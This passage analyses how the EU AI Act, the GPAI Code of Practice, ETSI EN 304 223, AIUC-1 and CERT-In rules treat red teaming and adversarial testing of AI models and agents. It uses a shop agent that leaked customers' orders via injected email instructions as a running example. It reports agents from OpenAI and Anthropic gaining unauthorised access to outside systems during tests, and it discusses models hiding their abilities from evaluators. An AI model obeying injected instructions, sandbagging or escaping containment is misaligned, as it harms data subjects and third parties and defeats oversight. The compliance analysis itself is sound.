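Article 55 refers to standardised protocols, but nobody has published a standard for red teaming, and the ISO/IEC project to write one is still at an early stage. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, reports that the lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities leads assessors to design their research inconsistently, and that its member firms differ in what they want from outside assessments.

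The phrase is also awkward because a protocol becomes standard after a committee has agreed on it, which takes years, while the state of the art in attacking language models changes within months. A provider that waited for a standard before testing would breach the article. If it instead invented a new method for every model, its testing would be up to date, but nobody could compare its results with those of other providers.

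The EU's code for these models deals with this mostly by not setting a fixed protocol. It asks for evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept among themselves as the best. The regulated companies therefore have a large say in the standard they must exceed.

A regulator can more easily check the code's three tests of rigour. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting, which large enough samples, repeated runs and a detailed reading of the transcripts help to show. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions. A provider could meet all three with a protocol it wrote itself,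 so in practice "standardised" probably means having a written method that somebody else can repeat. The Commission has not yet issued a decision under the article that confirms or rejects this reading.

The code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Such testing can't follow a full script, so a provider should report it separately from the tests that produce a success rate.

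### What the Code of Practice asks of an evaluation

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code written by independent experts, came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. According to its recitals, that chapter concerns models, not AI systems.

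Signatories have to assess four risks for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories to the code also have to consider other risks, such as those to public mental health, privacy or non-discrimination, and add any that turn out to be systemic. For each risk, they write scenarios and then evaluate the model. Red teaming is one of the methods the code lists, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. The code doesn't make any one method compulsory, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing, so a signatory that relied on benchmarks alone would have trouble complying with the law even if that seemed to fit the code.

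The code requires evaluators to draw out the model's full capabilities, which it calls elicitation. They must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. They should also reduce the risk that the model hides its abilities during a test. If a provider's safety case depends on its safeguards, the evaluators must attack them, for example with jailbreaks or by fine-tuning the model to remove its refusals.

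Dreadnode's test of Llama 4 Scout didn't claim to meet the code, but a comparison shows how far an export from its platform would go as evidence for the AI Act:

| Subject | The code, for a full assessment | The Llama 4 Scout run |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Written scenarios for each systemic risk | 68 goals for harmful or biased content |
| Attacks | As strong as those of the relevant attackers, with fine-tuning and tools as appropriate | Prompts, through three attack methods |
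| Access | As appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's internal signals | A model on a hosting service |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | About three hours |
| Team | Technical skill and knowledge of the risk, such as biology for biological weapons | A software agent and an operator who wrote no code |
| Records | Results, method and scoring, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Every conversation, scored by another model |

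An automated run that repeats the same attacks on each new version would fit much better among the lighter evaluations that signatories to the code carry out between full assessments. These evaluations happen at set points, for example after a certain amount of training. They can be automated and don't have to meet the stricter conditions.

The code sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains why a model in each tier is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The decision about whether the risk is acceptable must include a safety margin for weak testing and for safeguards that attackers get around. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation write its own criteria. But a signatory to the code that finds the risk unacceptable has promised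 not to go ahead until it has reduced the risk, and it has to justify its decision to a regulator.

### The model report

The signatory includes the justification in a Safety and Security Model Report and gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

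The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, along with the tests, scoring, elicitation methods and testers' resources. The AI Office should therefore see the attacks that failed as well as those that worked.

The random samples let the AI Office read what the model wrote instead of relying on the provider's summary. Five samples are enough to notice a badly designed test or an odd scoring rule. They are far too few to check a success rate, but the AI Office can ask for more.

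The signatory updates the report when something undermines its reasoning, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model or a better attack method. It also sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It keeps documentation of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

Customers see much less. Under the code, signatories have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. A company that builds on the model can't expect to audit the red-team evidence.

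The chapter also uses "red-teaming" in a second sense. Its security measures include frequent red-teaming of network and physical access to protect the model from theft. This falls under the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) and resembles a conventional penetration test. A report that claims to cover "red teaming under the Code of Practice" should therefore specify whether the testers attacked the model itself or the network and physical security protecting it.

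### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. "Independent" means that the evaluator doesn't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and that the provider doesn't control its conclusions. A red-team firm that earned most of its income from one model company would struggle to qualify. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and proper information security. The provider must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

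A signatory can go without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable because few firms are qualified, but it will be hard to verify, since a company could offer terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office would need to see the call, the applications and the reasons for rejecting them.

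The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight capability benchmarks, though a negligible margin or a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk is allowed. The exemption also requires that the provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise and knows of no difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards that could materially increase it. It suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model.

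The weak point is the reference model, which can be any model that went on the market before the code came out, as long as the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Nobody outside the company needs to have tested it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in a summary for its comparison of company practices, describes the exempt model as "already proven comparably safe", but the criteria don't guarantee this.

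A red-team finding can defeat this exemption. If testers find that a known jailbreak works on the new model but fails on the reference model, the provider knows that their safeguards differ. It must then show that the difference doesn't materially increase the risk, or bring in outside evaluators. Because this gives providers some incentive not to test thoroughly, the AI Office should ask what adversarial testing a provider did before claiming the exemption. The model report has to explain the claim.

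After release, signatories also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and their disclosure procedures normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These tests could become the most useful public evidence, since the model report stays mostly confidential.

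### Who signed, and what signing is worth

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 signatories of the whole code in August 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which makes Llama, isn't on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many signatories are smaller companies whose models probably carry no systemic risk, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them.

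Not signing doesn't remove the duty, since Article 55 applies to every provider whose model qualifies. Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

| Route | What the provider does | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Follows an approved code | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, until a harmonised standard exists |
| Harmonised standard | Meets the standard | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duty |
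| Other means | Shows that its own approach is adequate | The Commission assesses it case by case |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body has written at the Commission's request. A presumption of conformity means that an authority must treat a provider who meets the standard as compliant unless the authority can show otherwise. The article grants this presumption only to harmonised standards, although some commentary attributes it to the Code of Practice as well.

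The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an "adequate" voluntary tool. According to the Commission, signatories that follow it will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that choose another method. But a signatory still has to show that it followed the code, and its signature is not evidence that it did. An auditor who reads "signatory of the GPAI Code, presumed compliant with Article 55" in a supplier's documents should treat the claim as a mistake and ask what the supplier has done.

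### High-risk systems and Article 15

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control. These rules apply to the finished system, whatever model it contains, so they cover far more companies than Article 55 does. A typical example would be a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants.

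Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, it needs measures against corrupted training data, tampered model components, inputs designed to make the model fail and attacks on confidentiality.

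Article 15 requires resistance to manipulated input but doesn't mention red teaming, and it lets the provider choose how to demonstrate that resistance. For a system that reads text from strangers, it is hard to see how anyone could do so without attacking the system. A red-team finding maps more directly to Article 15 than to Article 55, because a successful attack counts against compliance with Article 15, while under Article 55 a documented successful attack is part of the evidence that the provider did its duty.

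Article 9, on risk management, requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. If a red team reports 12 successful attacks in 200 attempts, the provider can use that figure under Article 9 only if it had decided in advance what rate would be too high. Improvised testing helps the provider decide which attacks to measure.

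None of these duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the delay was meant to give time for the necessary harmonised standards to be put in place. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's original proposal, which would have tied the delay to the readiness of the standards. The adopted text sets fixed dates, so the duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are late again.

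The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Meeting a standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 15 only after the Commission publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a report that calls a system "conformant with the harmonised standard for Article 15" is premature.

Systems in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and stay outside Article 15 as long as it made no significant design changes. An auditor would therefore need the tool's change history as well as its test reports.

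### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, the third European standards body, has published a standard that companies can already use. EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on an earlier ETSI specification and a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover a system from design to end of life.

Under ETSI's principle on testing and evaluation, developers must test the models and systems they release as part of a security assessment. Operators must test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's support. ETSI also recommends using independent security testers with relevant skills, having developers share their findings with operators, and checking whether a model's output would let users work out secrets about the model or its training data. Because independent testing is a recommendation and not a requirement, a company can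 conform without hiring an outside red team.

These provisions suit ordinary companies better than Article 55 does, because they don't depend on how much computation went into the model. ETSI's definition of developers includes those who adapt a model or system as well as those who create one. A company that builds a support agent on a rented model is probably both developer and operator, and would have to test in both roles. A red-team report on the finished agent, dated before launch, is good evidence of that testing. But ETSI doesn't set a number of attempts or a maximum success rate, so the report shows only that a test took place and what it covered.

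EN 304 223 is a European standard, but that alone doesn't make it a harmonised one. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC. A company can cite conformity with EN 304 223 as part of its evidence of good security, but gets no presumption of conformity with Article 15 or Article 55.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can request documents, access models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

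The procedural rules, which came into force on 10 August, let the Commission request unusually broad access. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they allow it to ask for source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it considers whether they have had contracts with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best red-teaming firms work for these companies, so the Commission may have few to choose from.

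So far the AI Office has used the mildest of its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the office sent in late August. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

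The requests became more pointed after two incidents in the summer. In July an OpenAI test went wrong and its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November the Office also asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

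In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined anyone under these rules.

Both incidents happened during tests, which makes the case legally difficult. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers have argued that this puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) gives this approach some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model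 as well as from its sale and use. The exemption is also weaker if the model is already on sale when the test goes wrong. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' argument is serious, and a court may have to decide.

The answer determines whether an accident during red teams' own work is a matter for the regulator. Under the Code of Practice, which both companies signed, signatories commit to assess risks throughout development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning that the model was involved. A signatory could therefore have promised to report something that the Act, on the lawyers' reading, doesn't cover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

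Virkkunen also said the AI Act obliges providers to have external experts test very capable models, but Article 55 only requires evaluation and adversarial testing, without specifying who does them. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, with its two exemptions. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its internal tests are an adequate alternative, but it would have to convince the Commission, which evidently disagrees.

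External testing can create security risks. According to KultureGeek, the Anthropic incidents happened because Irregular, the company's testing partner, misconfigured what should have been a simulation and left the model with real internet access. The code requires external evaluators to have information security protocols, and auditors should make containment of the test environment one of their first checks.

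Small providers and their customers may see corrective orders before fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that these orders will outnumber large penalties in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt a business more than a fine.

### The shop's support agent

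The online shop in the running example rents its model from another company. Writing a system prompt, connecting the agent to its order database and adding an email filter don't make the shop the provider of a general-purpose model. It could become one by retraining the model on a very large scale, but hardly any shop would do that. Article 55 therefore doesn't apply to the shop, and the tag "EU AI Act, Article 55" beside its finding is wrong. If the rented model carries systemic risk, the duty belongs to the company that made it. That company can't count the shop's 200 emails as its own adversarial testing, because the shop sent them to test one application for a leak of order data.

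Article 15 doesn't apply either, since answering customers' questions about orders is not a high-risk use. It would apply if the shop used the same agent to sort applications for warehouse jobs.

Article 50 of the Act does apply. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, so the shop's automated replies have to make this clear. The shop's red team tested for leaked orders, so it has no evidence on this. It would be useful to also ask the agent, in many different ways, whether it is a person. If it claims to be "Anna from customer service", that finding maps properly to the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* explains that national authorities enforce the rules for systems like this one. The AI Office would be responsible if the shop had bought a finished agent from the company that made the model.

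Article 89(2) also lets the shop, as a company that builds on a general-purpose model, complain to the Commission that the model's provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The leak is poor grounds for a complaint, because a model can follow a hidden instruction in 6% of attempts even after its provider has tested it thoroughly. The shop would have a better case if the provider had refused to supply the technical information it owes to companies that build on its model. Signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to supply this information within 14 days of a request, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay.

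The finding bears most directly on the General Data Protection Regulation, which predates the AI Act. The regulation requires the shop to protect its customers' personal data, and Article 32 calls for regular testing of the measures that do so. The red-team record helps show that the shop does this testing, but it is also evidence that the protection was inadequate. If the leaked order belonged to a real customer, the shop also has to decide whether the disclosure was a personal data breach that it must report to the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

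## AIUC-1: a certificate that requires repeated adversarial tests

AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, requires adversarial tests as a condition of its certificate, repeated at least every three months. The EU AI Act does not explicitly require most companies that build AI agents to run such tests before release. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the scheme in July 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that the company had raised $15 million and that one of its three founders had been chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

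AIUC calls AIUC-1 a standard, and its chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes it as "precise enough that you can go and audit companies against it" in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview from Orrick, the law firm that helped create AIUC-1. The requirements are fairly precise about which risks a company has to test but much less precise about what counts as passing.

### The requirements

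AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In July 2026 it sent the current release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, as a supplement to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That release has 51 active requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Active requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Limits on the data an agent can reach; prevention of personal data leaks |
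| B. Security | 10 | Adversarial testing; detection of hostile input |
| C. Safety | 12 | A list of risks for the agent; prevention of harmful or off-topic output |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Prevention of invented facts and unsafe tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures; a named person who approves each important change |
| F. Society | 2 | Guardrails against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |

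Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have. At least five requirements are optional, including the one on flagging high-risk output for human review, and others depend on what the agent can do. For example, an agent that only writes text faces different requirements from one that runs code, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind AIUC-1.

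Six requirements deal with adversarial robustness or testing by third parties:

| Requirement | Subject of the test | Examples in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Adversarial robustness | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, simulated malicious tool calls |
| C010 | Harmful output | Angry replies, high-risk advice, bias, deception |
| C011 | Out-of-scope output | Political discussion, healthcare advice |
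| C012 | Customer-defined risk | Further high-risk output from the company's own list of risks |
| D002 | Hallucinations | None |
| D004 | Tool calls | Unauthorised actions, access to restricted information |

Five of the six requirements explicitly tell the company to appoint expert third parties at least every three months. B001, the one closest to red teaming, mentions third-party testing in its title, but its text requires only an "adversarial testing program", and the quarterly interval appears in the controls underneath. AIUC elsewhere lists B001 among the requirements that external evaluation covers, so a company that relied on its own red team would probably struggle in the audit.

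The controls under B001 also cover a taxonomy of attacks, restricted access to the test records, and an owner and deadline for each fix. AIUC's example of a taxonomy is the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, although the same filing cites the 2025 edition among its sources. An auditor should ask which edition the testers used.

C012 depends on the company's own list of risks. If the online shop in the running example never listed disclosing other people's orders as a risk, C012 would not lead to a test for it, though the tests of prompt injection and tool calls might still find the leak.

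### From gap review to certificate

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, puts the usual duration at four to eight weeks. Together with AIUC's account of who issues the certificate, it gives this sequence:

1. The company decides which agents to certify, usually starting with those that have the most autonomy or the most sensitive data.
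2. AIUC's team reviews the company's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures, and identifies gaps.
3. AIUC's team works with the company to close the gaps, including changes to the technology.
4. AIUC attacks the agent with adversarial scenarios that cover prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls, hallucinations and harmful output.
5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the company conforms to the standard.
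6. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

The certificate is valid for twelve months, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) by Mindgard, which sells automated red teaming. AIUC tests the agent again each quarter, and the certified company must pass those tests to keep its certificate.

AIUC tests after the repairs, so the results describe the agent that customers will use. But a buyer who reads only the final results won't learn what was wrong a month earlier, or whether the company fixed the cause or just the symptom.

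### Who audits, and what accreditation covers

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while the auditors handle the operational side. Schellman (2026) announced in February that it would collect audit evidence and write the reports while AIUC did the technical evaluation. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* calls the firm's part the "Operational Controls Audit", which covers governance, policies, processes and controls. Mindgard says the auditor is also responsible for the adversarial testing, but AIUC's account contradicts this.

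The audit can still be fairly technical. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. It names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors. All of these firms sell the audits they describe.

The value of an auditor's accreditation depends on who grants it and what it covers. AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard, AIUC-1. Sensiba's accreditation is provisional until it completes a "witness audit", in which the accrediting body normally watches the auditor at work. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 get their accreditation from bodies that don't write the standard, such as ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in Britain.

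BSI describes itself on its AIUC-1 page as a "triple accredited Certification Body for ISO/IEC 42001", and Schellman mentions its ANAB accreditation for the same standard in its announcement. These accreditations are relevant to the firms' general competence in auditing AI management, but they don't mean that ANAB, RvA or UKAS has assessed the firms' AIUC-1 work. A procurement officer reading quickly could easily think they do.

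### Independence and the insurance argument

The main worry about AIUC-1, as security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, is that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be less thorough.

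AIUC adds to the problem by helping companies close their gaps, then testing the agent and deciding on the certificate itself. The independence rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid this combination. AIUC-1 is not an ISO scheme, so AIUC breaks no rule, but a buyer who is used to ISO certificates may assume a separation that doesn't exist here. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, which counts in the audit's favour but doesn't change AIUC's dual role.

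AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to test accurately, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. Goldman reports that Kvist cites two precedents. Car insurers built crash-test standards, and the insurance industry gave rise to UL, which tests the safety of electrical appliances. An insurer that bases its prices on safety needs to know how safe a system is, and it can demand safety measures from customers who want cover.

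The strength of this reply depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. By this account, AIUC designs and prices the policies and earns commission, while a licensed carrier pays the claims. Beazley is named as one such carrier. Part of the commission may depend on how many claims come in. If so, AIUC would lose some income after a year with many claims, but far less than the carrier. Mindgard is a vendor relaying press reports, so it is worth confirming the arrangement with AIUC.

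The incentive has two other limits. AIUC loses nothing if a certified agent causes harm but its owner has no policy, or if the harm never leads to a claim. If the shop's agent disclosed one order to a stranger, the customer might never find out. The founders' argument is therefore strongest for large, visible losses by insured companies and weak for small leaks. The carrier may have a better reason than AIUC to check the tests, and a buyer could ask whether the carrier has done so.

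AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 too. AIUC currently does all the recurring technical evaluations, so if its tests miss a kind of attack, that gap affects every certified agent.

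### What "more than 5,000" counts

Mindgard says AIUC's test has over 5,000 adversarial scenarios. Schellman refers to "thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real-world incidents", and Sensiba refers to thousands of adversarial prompts. Scenarios and prompts are different units, because one scenario may take several prompts and a tester can run the same scenario many times.

Mindgard explains that the figure describes coverage across attack categories, so it includes many versions of the same technique. A tester might type an injection directly, hide it in a tool's output, or translate it into another language, and each version would count. Mindgard reasonably adds that the number matters less than whether the scenarios fit the agent's tools and permissions.

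A large total can also hide a serious failure. Suppose AIUC ran 5,000 scenarios against the shop's agent, 100 of them with an instruction hidden in an email, and six of those 100 caused a leak. The leak rate for that route would be 6%, the same as in the shop's own test. If no other attack worked, the agent would still have withstood about 99.9% of the scenarios. A buyer therefore needs results for each route of attack.

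The six testing requirements name the subjects to test and give examples. They set no number of attempts, no scoring rule and no maximum failure rate. C010 mentions ToxiGen, a public benchmark for toxic text, as one possible basis for the method. Under C001, the company sets severity grades to suit its own risk tolerance. AIUC's threshold for its own scenarios may be in its test reports or contracts, but readers can't work it out from these requirements.

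AIUC has, however, advised the Financial Stability Board that the evidence for a high-risk system may include test methods, conditions, data, acceptance criteria, limitations and results, as well as findings, fixes and retests. A buyer could ask AIUC and the vendor for each of these items.

Zeltser also advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, because AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and the vendor decides what to certify. He suggests asking for the latest quarterly retest too, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

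He warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The standard's wording supports him most clearly on society, where a company may "implement or document" guardrails against cyber misuse and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. In the safety domain, C010 to C012 require outside tests, but it is difficult to judge whether a reply counts as harmful. Even Resilient Cyber, which supports the standard, calls this domain "incredibly opaque and subjective".

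### An auditor's evidence compared with a tag

An AIUC-1 auditor starts with a requirement and collects evidence about the controls that are supposed to meet it. AIUC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The evidence would include:

- the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools (D003.1)
- limits on how often or how much it can pay out (D003.2)
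- records of its tool calls (D003.3)
- an outside test that tries to make it act beyond its authority (D004.1)

An auditor with these four records can tell whether the agent had a payment limit, whether the limit was switched on and whether it held under attack. The tool-call records also cover the weeks between tests. If the test fails, the auditor knows which control to check first, which a preset tag such as LLM01:2025 doesn't show.

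The buyer is in a weaker position than the auditor. A certificate without its report gives the buyer less detail than a tagged finding with the full conversation attached, which the buyer can at least read.

AIUC also publishes crosswalks from AIUC-1 to other frameworks. Resilient Cyber lists the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, ATLAS, the OWASP LLM list, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the GDPR. These crosswalks link requirements to each other, so they can't be applied to a particular agent until someone checks which requirements its owner chose. For example, AIUC's filing includes a mapping to the Financial Stability Board's draft practices, which AIUC describes as illustrative. Apart from the log of what the agent did, all the evidence it lists for human oversight comes from optional requirements or supplemental controls, such as human approval for sensitive tool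 calls. A certified agent could therefore have very little of the oversight that the mapping appears to cover.

Mindgard makes the same point about the law, noting that AIUC-1 certification doesn't by itself demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act.

### Whether the leak would block certification

If the shop applied for AIUC-1, an auditor could use its red-team record (12 leaks before the email filter, none after it) as follows:

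| Requirement | What the shop's record shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A003, limits on data access | The agent can read every customer's orders | A permission that restricts it to the sender's orders |
| A006, personal data leaks | A leak, a safeguard and a successful retest of one attack | Tests of other ways to extract the data |
| B001, adversarial robustness | One exercise on one route | A programme that covers other attacks and repeats them quarterly |
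| B002, detection of hostile input | A filter that caught the testers' emails | Alerts, incident logs and quarterly reviews of the filter |
| D004, tool calls | An indirect sign that the agent looks up orders it shouldn't | An outside test of what the agent does with its tools |

A003 and A006 fit the shop's leak better than A005, despite A005's title, "Prevent cross-customer data exposure". The controls under A005 refer to competitors' data and separate encryption for each tenant, so its "customers" are mainly businesses that share a vendor's system.

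The original 12 leaks probably wouldn't block the certificate, because AIUC's process allows time for repairs before the technical tests and the shop has already made one. AIUC would then send its own hidden instructions, and some might get past the filter. Whether a single leak in that test would fail the agent depends on AIUC's threshold.

The database permission is a more serious obstacle. A003 requires safeguards that limit an agent's access according to its task and the user's role, and an agent that answers one customer's email doesn't need other customers' orders. The filter makes the access harder to abuse but doesn't limit it. Based on the wording of A003, an auditor should not accept the filter as a substitute for limiting access, even if it stopped every attack in the test. The shop could pass once it narrowed the permission.

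Goldman reports that AIUC's pricing reflects how safe a system is, so a weakness that doesn't prevent certification could still raise the shop's premium. Such a policy could cover losses such as a leak of customers' personal data.

The quarterly retest would show whether the repair still works after the shop has changed its prompts, model or filter. Resilient Cyber argues that a one-off assessment tells a buyer almost nothing about an agent's behaviour six months later. Four tests a year are an improvement on one, but an agent can still change between tests. If the shop replaced the model in early April, just after a test in late March, the next scheduled outside test might not take place until late June. Until then, a buyer would have to rely on the shop's own checks. E004 requires an accountable person to approve a change of model, and C002 requires the shop to test the new model internally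 before deploying it.

AIUC expands its scenarios every quarter, according to Mindgard, so the retest can include attacks that didn't exist when the shop built its filter. This also makes quarterly results hard to compare. If the share of successful attacks rises from 1% to 3%, the agent may have become weaker or the attacks stronger. The shop should ask AIUC for separate results on the scenarios it ran in both quarters.

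In mid-2026, Mindgard found no public procedure for a company that fails a quarterly test and no stated grace period. A company should read AIUC's page on maintaining certification before it promises a customer that it will stay certified. The contract with that customer should also require the company to report a failed retest, because the date on the certificate won't show it.

The shop might instead buy a support agent that already has an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate would cover the configuration that AIUC and the auditor examined, but the shop would connect the agent to its own order database and incoming mail. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certification doesn't demonstrate that a specific use is properly configured and controlled, so the shop would still have to send its own 200 test emails.

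## Audits set out by governments: India's CERT-In guidelines and US state laws

AIUC decides what an AIUC-1 audit covers and which firms may carry it out. Some governments now make similar decisions for AI audits. On 4 November 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national cybersecurity agency, published version 1.0 of its AI Security Auditing Guidelines. The guidelines sort AI systems into four risk tiers and set the depth of each audit by tier. In the United States, Illinois and California have passed laws on AI auditors.

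### What the Indian guidelines cover

The CERT-In guidelines have a far wider scope than Article 55 of the EU AI Act. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), they cover AI systems that organisations in India develop, buy, deploy or operate, and systems that process Indian data or serve Indian users. A company that rents its model from a vendor is still covered. The guidelines exclude fixed-rule automation that involves no statistical learning, and they distinguish academic research from systems that enter a pilot or production.

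The guidelines would therefore cover the online shop in the running example if it had customers in India, even if it had no office there. They would not cover a shop that answered emails with fixed templates chosen by keyword.

### Four tiers of inherent risk

An organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, and the combined score places it in Tier 1 (Low), Tier 2 (Moderate), Tier 3 (High) or Tier 4 (Critical). Legal 500 names seven of the factors: seriousness of possible harm, autonomy, data sensitivity, scale of impact, exposure, reversibility, and how well anyone can assess the system.

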